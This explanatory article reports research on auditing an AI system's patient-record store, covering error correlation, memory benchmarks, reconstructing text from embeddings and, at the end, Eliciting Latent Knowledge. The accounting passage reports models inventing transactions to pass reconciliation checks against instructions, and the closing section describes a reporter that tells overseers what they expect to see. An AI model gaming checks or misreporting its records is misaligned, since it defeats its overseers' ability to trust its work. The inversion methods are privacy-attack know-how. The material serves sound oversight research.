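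Researchers have since applied metamorphic testing to other AI models. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, tested neural networks that decide how much each generator on a power grid should produce. They wrote 13 relations, such as that renumbering the grid's connection points shouldn't change the electricity, and tried them on 17 configurations, only two of which were trained models. Every configuration failed at least six relations, and at least four even with a tolerance a thousand times looser. In one of the trained models, they traced some of the failures to the software that prepares the grid data for the network, including an indexing bug. They could do this because they had the code, whereas a clinic with access only to outputs could report the inconsistency but not its cause.

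A violation indicates an error only if the relation really holds. Replacing "Is Ana allergic to penicillin?" with "Can Ana take amoxicillin?" changes the question, since Ana might have to avoid amoxicillin because of another medicine. Fluri and colleagues therefore checked their reworded questions by hand. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair solved sample grids with conventional software before and after each change, and did not apply a relation to any grid where the two solutions differed in cost by more than a billionth.

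### What relations miss

Store B, which lacks patient 61,207's allergy, is wrong about this clinic, but it could be correct for an otherwise identical clinic where nobody ever recorded the allergy. Any rule that holds for every possible set of records also holds for that clinic's, so B will satisfy every such rule if it answers faithfully from the records it has. Adding more of these rules won't reveal the missing allergy. The clinic needs a fact from outside the store, such as the entry in its log.

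Database testers have met the same problem. A database can often carry out a query in several ways, or *plans*, and a natural check is to compare their results. *Detecting Logic Bugs of Join Optimizations in DBMS* (2026) points out that some bugs make several plans return the same wrong result. Its method, TQS, therefore generates queries together with their correct results, so it does rely on ground truth.

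A system can also pass by doing nothing. In DELEGATE-52, a model that returned every document unchanged would score 100%. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of the steps, and only part in 16.7%. A partial edit is easier to undo, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

The power-grid networks show that consistency can be misleading. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair compared trained networks with copies that had random weights and were useless for running a grid. The trained network was less consistent than the random copies in 55 of 60 comparisons for one design and in 50 of 58 for another. Random networks can look consistent because their outputs hardly change with the input.

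The remedy is to pair each rule that forbids a change with one that requires a change. Suppose the clinic adds a penicillin allergy for an invented patient. The system's answer about her should change, the total should go up by exactly one, and the answers about other patients should stay the same. A store that had silently stopped accepting updates would pass every rewording test but fail this one, because the clinic knows what it just sent without relying on the store.

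### Asking a second system

The clinic would probably discover that patient 61,207's allergy is missing if it asked a second system with its own store the same question. The second store has to be built from the clinic's log, because a copy of the first store would also lack the allergy. Both systems would still give the blood group that the nurse mistyped.

How much a second system helps depends on whether the two go wrong on the same questions. Suppose that each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on

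0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of questions, or about one a day out of 500. But if the second system fails on 60% of the questions that the first gets wrong, both are wrong on

0.05 × 0.60 = 3%

of questions, or 15 a day. That is 12 times as many, from two systems whose individual error rates haven't changed.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested engineers' hope that separate teams would make different mistakes. They took 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently from the same specification, and ran each on a million random inputs. Most of the programs very rarely failed, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption with 99% confidence.

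The programs didn't have to share any code for this to happen, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one question in 12 is hard, and each of the clinic's two systems gets 60% of the hard questions wrong and every easy one right. Each system is then wrong on 5% of all questions. If their errors on any given hard question are independent, both are wrong on 36% of the hard questions, which is 3% of all questions. These are the same error rates as in the bad case above.

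Language models do have other things in common, such as training data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one of them, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. (This 60% is a different quantity from the 60% in the calculation above, which is only an assumption. Kim and colleagues counted how often two wrong answers match, and not how often the second model fails when the first does.)

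Both quantities matter to a clinic that compares two systems. If both systems are wrong on the same 15 questions each day and give matching wrong answers to 60% of them, the clinic will miss the errors on nine questions and see disagreements on the other six.

Buying the second system from a different company doesn't reduce shared errors much. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors, two models from the same company gave matching wrong answers only about 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies on one leaderboard, and 2 points more often on the other. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their makers and designs differed. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since two good models would both be marked wrong for the same right answer. But the result still suggests that the two best models on the market could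 work less well as a pair than their scores imply.

More recent measurements support the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 75% of the time, their majority vote would be right on about 98% of questions.

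*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured forecasting errors on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of the models' correlation must come from the events, because a surprising outcome shifts every forecaster's error in the same direction. The comparison with humans is also rough, because the human range comes from earlier research.

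Using one model to grade another causes a related problem. When Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as correct, that model overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answers were wrong. A clinic that grades its store with a less accurate model will therefore count some of the store's correct answers as mistakes.

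It is more promising to pair an AI system with something that works on entirely different principles, such as a keyword search over the clinic's log, because a second system is useful to the extent that it fails in different places. The keyword search will make plenty of mistakes. For example, it will miss an allergy that a nurse recorded under a brand name, but an AI system might well get that one right.

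### Estimating error rates from disagreement

If errors really are independent, the clinic can work out how often each system is wrong just by counting how often they disagree. Take yes/no questions, such as whether a patient has a penicillin allergy, and let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two systems. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is

d₁₂ = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

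which rearranges to

1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

This is one equation with two unknowns, so two systems aren't enough. A third system gives three pairs and therefore three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that involve system 1 and dividing by the other one leaves

(1 − 2e₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃)

Suppose systems 1 and 2 disagree on 14% of questions, 1 and 3 on 23%, and 2 and 3 on 26%. The right-hand side is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so 1 − 2e₁ = 0.9 and system 1 is wrong 5% of the time. The same method, which doesn't require looking up any patients, gives 10% for system 2 and 20% for system 3.

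The clinic also has to assume that each system is right more than half the time, because three systems with error rates of 95%, 90% and 80% would disagree exactly as often as these three do. Any system worth paying for should meet that condition, but their errors may not be independent.

Shared errors make the estimate too low. Suppose three systems are each wrong on 5% of questions, and every pair is wrong together on 3%. Each pair then disagrees on only 4% of questions, 2% when one system is wrong alone and 2% when the other is. From this, the formula gives an error rate of 2.0% for each system, less than half the true rate. The estimate falls further as the systems share more of their errors. If they share all of them, they never disagree, and the estimated error rate is zero for all three.

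Whenever two systems disagree, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least their disagreement rate, even if their errors are not independent. If they disagree on 4% of questions, at least one of them has an error rate of 2% or more. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on their error rates, because two systems can agree on any number of wrong answers.

The clinic can look for those shared errors by spot-checking questions on which the systems agree. With 500 yes/no questions a day and 4% disagreement, staff would look into all 20 disagreements and compare a random sample of the agreed answers with the truth. In this example, about 3.1% of the agreed answers are wrong, so staff would find about nine errors in 299 checks.

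## Experiments on whether good performance shows that the records are good

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that an AI system's good performance does not show that its records are good. In one, an assistant with no memory completed 1,549 of 1,550 tasks, and no assistant with a memory did better. In another, AI models kept passing the checks on a company's books while the balances drifted about half a million dollars from a human accountant's. Most people judge an AI system by whether it does its job, so they will probably assume that the records of the clinic's system are in order if it drafts good letters and staff like using it.

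### Assistants with and without a memory

In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) created 50 simulated users. Each was a language model playing a person with a detailed biography and 31 hidden facts about their skills, knowledge, past, self-image and preferences, such as a liking for blunt feedback. For each fact, the researchers generated an ordinary request that could bring the fact up without asking for it. In one case, a user asked how to decide whether to pay off a loan early, and over five turns their replies showed that they preferred keeping an emergency fund to saving a little interest. A separate model read each request in isolation and rejected or rewrote any whose wording gave the fact away.

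The assistant worked through one user's 31 requests with the same memory, then started afresh with the next user. The five settings differed only in the type of memory. At the end, a *reader* model tried to reconstruct each fact from the memory, once with the whole store and once with only the five records that the system's own search returned. A judge model graded each attempt from 0 to 1.

| Setting | What the memory holds | Tasks completed | Score from the whole store | Score from search |
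|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 99.94% | 0 | Not applicable |
| Verbatim | Every turn, word for word | 99.94% | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| A-Mem | Linked notes that a model writes and revises | 99.94% | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem0 | Facts that a model extracts and merges | 99.87% | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| Mem-T | Records that a specially trained model manages | 99.94% | 0.130 (store too large to read) | 0.465 |

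Satisfaction ratings were hardly more informative. Simulated users rated the assistant without a memory 4.59 out of 5 and the others 4.62 to 4.66. The assistant could meet nearly every request using only the current conversation. Explaining how to compare a loan rate with a savings rate, for example, doesn't require knowing the user's past. Similarly, a system that drafts referral letters from notes that staff paste in would draft them just as well if its store were empty.

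### What the two readings diagnose

If the reader can't find a fact even with the whole store, the system may never have written it down, in which case a clinic would have to restore the record from its log. If the reader finds the fact in the whole store but not in the search results, the search isn't returning it, and the clinic has to fix the search. The reader recovered 982 of the 1,550 facts well (a grade of at least 0.75) from the whole verbatim store, but only 682 from its search results. So at least 300 facts were in the store but couldn't be recovered well from the search results. For A-Mem, the reader recovered 950 facts well from the whole store and 769 from the search results.

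The verbatim store kept every word of every conversation, yet its whole-store score was only 0.624. Ma and colleagues blamed the memory for 481 of its failures because a judge model classified the fact as disclosed by the user. But this store can't have lost anything, so the reader or one of the judges must have made a mistake. The score of 0.624 is therefore better read as an approximate ceiling for this test than as a sign that the system lost 38% of what users said. By that standard, A-Mem and Mem0 lost very little when they wrote their notes. A-Mem scored higher than the verbatim store when records were retrieved by search, so rewriting can make records easier to find.

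Mem-T's store held 471 records per user with an average of 1,015 characters each. The total, about 480,000 characters, was more than the reader could take in at once. The researchers deliberately made no allowance for size, so the score of 0.130 mostly measures the reader's limit. A clinic could run into the same limit if it used a language model to audit its store.

Averages also don't show which facts are at risk. Preferences scored about 0.77 when the reader had the whole store. Past events scored 0.42 to 0.45 with the whole store and 0.23 to 0.35 through search. The reader usually had to connect an event with its consequence to recover it, and a system can record one without the other. "Rash after amoxicillin" is a fact of this kind.

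The users were simulated and were instructed to volunteer relevant past events, and real patients may be less forthcoming. The same model, GPT-5.4-mini, also did the reconstruction, grading and diagnosis. When people checked 86 of its verdicts on whether a user had disclosed a fact, they agreed with 71. They confirmed the disclosure in only 22 of 30 failures that the model attributed to memory. Other judge models gave the same rankings except where two scores were less than 0.03 apart. The three usable whole-store scores are all that close to one another.

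### Books that balance but are wrong

A system that can write to its own records can make them fit whatever check it has to pass. In 2025 the AI vendor Penrose published AccountingBench, in which AI models closed a real software company's books month by month for a year. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but later differed by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. DELEGATE-52 similarly found that performance on short runs was a poor predictor of performance on long ones.

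The models had to pass *reconciliation* checks, which compare the books with another source, such as a bank statement. Suppose the bank reports a balance of $10,000 and the books show $9,400. An honest bookkeeper would look for the missing $600, but a made-up sale of $600 would also pass the check. Penrose found models "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones" to make the numbers add up, although their instructions explicitly forbade it. In a discussion on frontpage, a copy of the Hacker News forum, readers quoted this finding from Penrose's page, and one pointed out that human bookkeepers do this too and call the result a plug entry.

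Similarly, a system that has lost track of a patient could invent one to make the clinic's three groups add up to 100,000, though comparing the names with the clinic's register would probably expose this.

Penrose, a vendor, tested models that are now more than a year old on one company's books. University researchers have since published an independent test, *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models 710 bundles of invoices, contracts and bank statements from invented businesses, including clinics. The models had to write the accounting entries, cite the documents behind each one and report a balance sheet. The researchers then recalculated the balance sheet from each model's entries. For DeepSeek Chat, 47.3% of the recalculated balance sheets were right but only 6.7% of the reported ones were, so its records were much better than its summary of them. Wrong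 citations could not be detected from either balance sheet. When Gemini 3 Flash had the right accounts and amount for an entry, it still cited the wrong documents 52% of the time.

Tumpati and colleagues also tried showing the models where their reported balance sheets disagreed with their entries. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying contradictions that the researchers had planted in the documents, where the right response was to report the problem and produce no balance sheet. Penrose also saw a system become less reliable about problems in the underlying records when it was under pressure to make its numbers agree, though FinBalance doesn't follow one set of books through a year or count invented transactions.

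Another commercial test shows that a single success proves little. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) built 160 tasks for the companies Mercor and Ramp. The best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. One model solved 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but none solved more than 2.6% in all eight. Human supervision may make up for much of this unreliability. *Public Accountant* cites a Stanford–MIT study in which accountants who used AI bookkeeping tools closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner with no loss of quality.

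Even when an agent fails honestly, its overall score gives the operator little information about the cause. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that matches 20,000 invoice lines with purchase orders. If the final ledger is wrong, the overall score is the same whether the agent looked up the wrong terms, made an arithmetic mistake, dropped one invoice, or slipped by one line and put every later decision on the wrong record.

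### Damage from repeated rewriting

One might expect consolidation to improve a memory, because it turns many experiences into a few useful lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using agents whose memories consisted of such lessons. A language model wrote the lessons from records of past tasks and revised them as new records came in, and the agents used the lessons on later tasks.

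The simplest experiment used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without a memory. The researchers supplied correct solutions as material for the lessons, so bad input couldn't be to blame for any damage. When the model revised the memory after each puzzle, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19 after ten rounds. When the model wrote the lessons from all the solutions together, GPT-5.4 still solved all 19, even after 50 rounds. (The abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles that GPT-5.4 failed, but in the results that is roughly the share it still solved.)

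Testing a model on puzzles it has just solved exaggerates the fall, because some of those successes were luck. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles. Without a memory, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle at least once but averaged 58.5%. With a memory, it averaged 55.1% after the first round and 38.5% after the tenth. The small initial drop could be chance, but the later drop is too large for that. The choice of puzzles also doesn't explain why the tenth round was so much worse than the first.

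Given the same material, agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, scored 17 to 38 points lower when the model updated the memory in batches than when it used all the material at once. Scores fell faster when batches mixed different kinds of task. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one method scored 0.64 with 8 examples in memory and 0.20 with 128, the same as with no memory. A clinic that tried such a system for a few weeks might see only the early improvement.

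Newer models showed a similar pattern when they had full control over their own memories:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The fall from the best score probably overstates the decline, because the best of several measurements tends to be a lucky one. Comparing the first and last columns is fairer. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 5 still gained 8 points from its memory, GLM 5.2 gained nothing, and the other two did 10 points worse than with no memory.

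Zhang and colleagues identified three mechanisms:

- The model merged experiences that didn't belong together. If it was free to keep raw examples, it eventually collected all six kinds of puzzle, but only after 568 examples. If it had to consolidate after every eight, it routinely mixed different kinds. The clinic's equivalent is the note that gives Ana her sister's allergy.
- Lessons lost the conditions under which they applied. Moving an object and cleaning it before moving it are similar tasks, and lessons from one misled the agent on the other. In a patient's record, "avoid ibuprofen while on warfarin" might become "avoid ibuprofen".
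- When the examples were all alike, the lessons fitted only those examples. Agents could repeat the same puzzles but failed on simple variations. A system that had learned where one laboratory prints its results might misread another laboratory's letters.

The researchers also restricted what the model could do at each update, while keeping the examples and their order the same:

| What the model could do | GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 steps |
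|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but their figures don't clearly support this. Restricting the model to adding lessons gained 6.8 points, while hiding the old lessons as well gained another 20. This suggests the old lessons' influence on new ones did more harm than rewriting in place.

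Raw records did best here, but in two of seven comparisons on ALFWorld and another benchmark, AppWorld, a consolidated memory beat every form of raw record. These memories all held advice about how to do tasks, so a store of facts about patients could lose much more or much less from consolidation. The results still strengthen the case for keeping a word-for-word log.

### Tracing a failure to a record

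If the system's work gets worse, the clinic has to find out whether the records are the cause. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without a memory. A judge model compared each failed run with a run without memory, found the first point where they differed and classified the cause.

| Cause | Failures |
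|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong lesson | 70 |
| It applied a valid lesson where the lesson didn't hold | 41 |
| It misused a valid lesson | 45 |
| It followed one lesson when the memory held a better one | 28 |
| Nothing in the agent's reasoning pointed to the memory | 171 |

So 52% of the failures involved a stored lesson, but only 20% involved a wrong one. Correcting every wrong lesson would have left most of the failures in place, because the agent often misused lessons that were right. (The judge could go only by the agent's written reasoning, which may not reveal the real cause.)

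Some failures would have happened anyway. When the researchers reran the agent without a memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved.

Lee and colleagues then built WikiTrace, a memory in which every lesson links to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record of that run. The system never edits a lesson after writing it. The agent is instructed to open the source if a lesson lacks a detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. For example, one rule in an earlier memory system was that a task was finished once an object stood beside a lit lamp. An agent that followed this rule failed, and the record behind the rule contradicted it.

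With WikiTrace, the agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it usually solved without a memory, compared with 6.5% when it had the same lessons without links. Failures from wrong or misapplied lessons fell from 26 to 13. The agent's average score over eight sets of tasks was 90.2 with WikiTrace, compared with 87.0 with the lessons alone and 79.5 without a memory. Each task cost 17% more with WikiTrace than with the lessons alone.

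The links may not explain all of the improvement, because WikiTrace's agent was also the only one told to check its lessons. It scored higher even in runs where it never opened a source, and in those runs it reported using 19–28% fewer lessons. A warning not to trust the memory might have produced part of this effect by itself. But when the agent did open a source, it changed its plan 43% of the time, so the sources were clearly useful too. Links make checking possible, but the agent can still misread what it finds.

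### Whether the history supports a memory

The clinic could try to catch bad memories before the system stores them. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) studied 400 memories that AI systems had written from long conversations, each with citations to its source passages. The citations fully supported only about half of the memories. Liu and Zhao then searched the earlier conversation for up to 12 more passages per memory and found the missing support for about 60% of the rest. An incomplete citation is therefore weak evidence that a memory is wrong.

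About a fifth of the memories remained unsupported. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive circle of friends. The stored memory wrongly combined these details, describing her as already building the academy with her friends' support. Some of the other unsupported memories may be valid, because the search could have missed the relevant passage. Language models also did most of the labelling, though people agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.

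Liu and Zhao asked three language models to decide which memories to store. Depending on the model and the method, they accepted 59–89% of the unsupported ones. Seeing more of the conversation helped all three keep valid memories with incomplete citations, but two also accepted more unsupported memories. Gemma's acceptance rate for these rose from 67% to 77%. Designs such as TRUSTMEM, which rely on a model's judgment of each update, may therefore let many bad updates through.

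Stricter checking can make models reject valid memories. When the researchers asked the models to verify four additional details, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed. A clinic that adds such a check needs to test it on memories it knows are good as well as on bad ones.

A check on the first version of a memory also won't catch later damage. When Gemma wrote the memories, 8.4% had the wrong timing when first extracted, and 69.7% did by the fourth round of rewriting. The share that confused plans, possibilities and completed events rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. In a clinic, this kind of error could turn "referred for surgery" into "had surgery". The mix of memories and citations changed between rounds, so rewriting may not fully account for both increases.

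### Questions that only the record can answer

Task success reveals the state of the records only to the extent that success depends on them. Suppose the system succeeds on a share s₀ of its tasks with an empty store and s₁ with a complete one. If a share d of the records it needs is missing, and a missing record is no better or worse than an empty store, its success rate is

S = s₁ − d(s₁ − s₀)

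In most of Ma and colleagues' settings, s₀ and s₁ were both 99.94%, so losing records from the store would not change the success rate. Suppose the clinic's system writes good letters 95% of the time with an empty store and 97% with a complete one. Losing a tenth of its records would spoil one more letter in every 500, which nobody would notice.

In Liu and Zhao's final experiment, by contrast, performance depended almost entirely on the records. They gave models questions that each required a particular memory, and kept the rest of the input the same. Leaving the memory out raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points, depending on the model. On questions like these, losing 1% of the needed records would lower the success rate by almost one percentage point. In a related test, replacing the correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 points, so the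 answers mostly followed the record even when it was wrong. An operator who knows the right answer can therefore detect both missing and distorted records.

"Is this patient allergic to penicillin?" is a poor question for testing the store. A language model whose store had lost every allergy record could answer "no" each time and be right for 91.6% of the clinic's patients. It would do much worse on "Which drug caused her rash, and in what month?" The clinic can screen its questions by putting them to the same model without access to the store and discarding any it still answers correctly.

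Ma and colleagues ran a similar comparison on tests of how well an assistant stays in character as its user. On the three measures that depend most on knowing the user, the assistant averaged 3.39 out of 5 without a memory and 3.72 to 3.77 with one. It scored a perfect 5 on toxicity without a memory, so including that measure in an overall score would have hidden the difference.

Adding an allergy for an invented patient, as in the tests of metamorphic relations, also makes the right answer depend on the record. The clinic could then delete records one at a time from a copy of the store to find the harmful ones. When Zhang and colleagues did this with the memory for the simulated shop, the agent succeeded more often after they removed one set of instructions, because those instructions had led it to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now".

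A system can answer correctly from the wrong record, even when nobody could answer the question without the store. If Ana and Ben both take 5 mg of warfarin, the system could answer a question about Ana from Ben's record. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports real examples from public test data, such as a question about one person's trip to a market that retrieved somebody else's note. The clinic can guard against this by giving each invented patient a unique dose and asking the provider for a list of the records used for each answer.

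Restricting each search to one patient's records would prevent such mix-ups and might improve the answers too. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a similar restriction raised the share of needed records among the top 20 results from 43% to 53%. But it doesn't separate old records from current ones. Outdated entries are needed to answer "How has her metformin timing changed?" but must be excluded when answering "When does she take metformin?" Wang and colleagues tried two methods of judging from the text alone whether a record was suitable for a question. When limited to rejecting at most 1% of the needed records, neither method detected any unsuitable ones. The clinic should therefore attach a patient number and a date to every update, so that ordinary software can filter the records.

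## Experiments in decoding unreadable records and confirming deletions

Researchers can often turn an embedding, which looks like a meaningless list of numbers, back into the text it came from. In one 2026 experiment, a program recovered 47% of short health-related texts word for word. The clinic may therefore be able to read parts of its store, although the same methods usually get longer texts wrong. Confirming that a deleted record is gone is much harder, because a search that finds nothing may have missed it.

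### Recovering text from an embedding

Nobody can run an embedding model backwards, but anyone with access to the model can check a guess. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, used this to build a program called Vec2Text:

1. A language model trained on millions of texts and their embeddings makes a first guess at the hidden text.
2. The program embeds the guess with the same embedding model that produced the target.
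3. A second language model takes the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a corrected text.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 50 times and moves to a new text only if its embedding is closer to the target.

If the hidden note is "Ana had a rash after amoxicillin", the first guess might be "Anna got a rash from antibiotics", and later rounds would fix the name and the drug.

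The first guess was never exactly right for 32-token passages (about 24 words) encoded with GTR, an open embedding model. Fifty rounds of correction raised exact recovery to 41%, and following several candidate texts at once raised it to 92%. With OpenAI's ada-002 model, the full method recovered 61% of texts about 32 tokens long but only 8% of those about 81 tokens long.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the published program and got mostly the same results, including the sensitivity to length. The program also recovered some leaked passwords from their embeddings, which is surprising because a password has little meaning for an embedding to capture.

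In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) retrained Vec2Text for two newer commercial models. They tested 800 texts of each type, all 60 to 80 characters long, about one line of a patient's notes.

| Type of text | Exact recovery, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Mistral's mistral-embed | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
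| The same instructions, reworded | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These figures probably understate what the method can do, because the program made at most five corrections and followed one candidate at a time. But the health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, and many may have followed patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". A language model can partly guess such a text without any embedding, and Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often this would happen.

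Morris and colleagues' test on hospital notes is closer to the clinic's situation. Vec2Text recovered the patient's full name in 89% of 32-token notes and the exact text in 26%. The names were invented replacements for real ones. It did worst on detailed descriptions, such as "hypoxic" or the time ventilation stopped. A clinic that decoded its store this way would therefore often identify the patient but get medical details wrong.

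### Checking a decoded text

The clinic can check the decoder's output by embedding the recovered text and comparing the result with the stored embedding. If the two differ only by rounding, the text is almost certainly right, because two different texts very rarely share an embedding.

A reconstruction can closely match the original text and still get an important detail wrong. Even when Vec2Text recovered only 8% of the longer texts exactly, its reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.99 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. "Warfarin 5 mg" and "warfarin 50 mg" could easily be that similar.

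Staff do not need to decode records that the clinic wrote itself, because they can embed the text in their log and compare the result with the store. Decoding is useful for entries that have no counterpart in the log, such as a summary that the AI system wrote and that survives only as an embedding. A one-line summary like "allergic to penicillin" is about the right length to decode.

All this assumes the clinic can use the provider's embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares several ways to reconstruct text and finds that each needs either the embedding model or some texts paired with their embeddings. A clinic with a log and a copy of its store can make such pairs, so it is better placed than a thief.

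*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs text from embeddings without prior training or a prior collection of text-embedding pairs. An ordinary language model proposes the text word by word, and the program scores the candidates with its own embedding model. It also sends a few candidates to the provider's embedding model and uses the results to learn, for this one text, how to convert its own embeddings into the provider's. The reconstructions are rough. For OpenAI's models, they scored about 26 out of 100 on a measure of word sequences shared with the original, on both web passages and medical abstracts. Vec2Text scored about 8 or 9, but Kim and colleagues gave it only 1,000 training texts from another source instead of its usual millions.

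*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes vec2vec, a program that translates embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without access to the unknown model or any paired examples. It relies on different embedding models arranging texts in similar patterns. A note about a rash lies near a note about an allergy in both models, even though the numbers are completely different. The program learns a translation that makes the unknown embeddings look like the known model's, keeps the distances between texts, and gives back the original embeddings when reversed. An existing decoder can then work on the translated embeddings.

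For one pair of models, 10,000 embeddings from the unknown model were too few to learn a useful translation. With 100,000, the number in the clinic's store, 85% of the translated embeddings were closer to the correct text's embedding than to any of about 8,000 others. Medical records were harder, and success ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models.

The decoded text revealed something about up to 80% of 50 company emails, as judged by a language model, but mostly just the gist. "The following expense report is ready for approval" was decoded as "The upcoming expense statement" followed by a garbled date. An outsider might learn from such output that Ana takes a blood thinner, a serious breach of her privacy, but the clinic couldn't use it to check her dose.

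A provider can try to prevent such breaches by adding random noise to every embedding. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original level, while search quality fell by 2%. Seputis and colleagues got a similar benefit from storing the numbers in each embedding less precisely. However, Kim and colleagues report that standard defences don't stop their method. To the extent that noise stops attackers, it also stops the clinic from reading its own store.

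### Reading a language model's internal states

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, at each token of the text it reads. Some systems save these states to avoid recomputing them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for models of the usual kind, two different texts almost never produce the same state at the last token. They found no exception in about five billion comparisons between real texts.

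They also wrote a program, SipIt, that recovers the text. A hidden state depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so the program can work from left to right. It tries possible first tokens until one produces the saved first state, then keeps that token and tries possible second tokens, and so on. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token text takes at most

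20 × 50,257 ≈ 1 million

attempts. Trying every possible 20-token text would take 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴. SipIt also uses the model's gradients to try likely tokens first.

The researchers tested the program on 100 known texts of 20 tokens each. It recovered every token of every text, in 28 seconds on average. Ten of the texts were random strings of tokens, so the program can't have been guessing from the patterns of ordinary language. It also recovered 50 texts of 10 tokens each from compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

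This is a much better result than anyone has achieved with embeddings, but it requires the model and the hidden state at every token. An embedding has only one list of numbers for the whole text, so a program can't confirm each word before moving on to the next. The proof implies that the final hidden state alone determines the entire text, but Nikolaou and colleagues left designing an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having a single right answer that is difficult to compute.

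SipIt also recovers only the model's input text. If the clinic's system was given "sister allergic to penicillin" and inferred that Ana has the allergy, SipIt would return only the text about her sister. It can't extract records that training has stored in a model's weights.

### Two kinds of reporter

To find out what the system has concluded, the clinic could use a second model that takes the hidden states as input and answers questions about them in plain English. Developers can train such a model on questions whose answers they know. But Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu argued in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) that a model can answer those questions correctly and still misreport what the system has concluded on others.

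They call the second model a *reporter*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera, people see a diamond that isn't there. The AI system may know about the theft, so its owners train a reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Training could produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the AI system knows, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that.

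In the clinic, the two would differ like this:

| Question | What the store holds | What staff believe | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's warfarin dose, which staff have checked | 5 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg |
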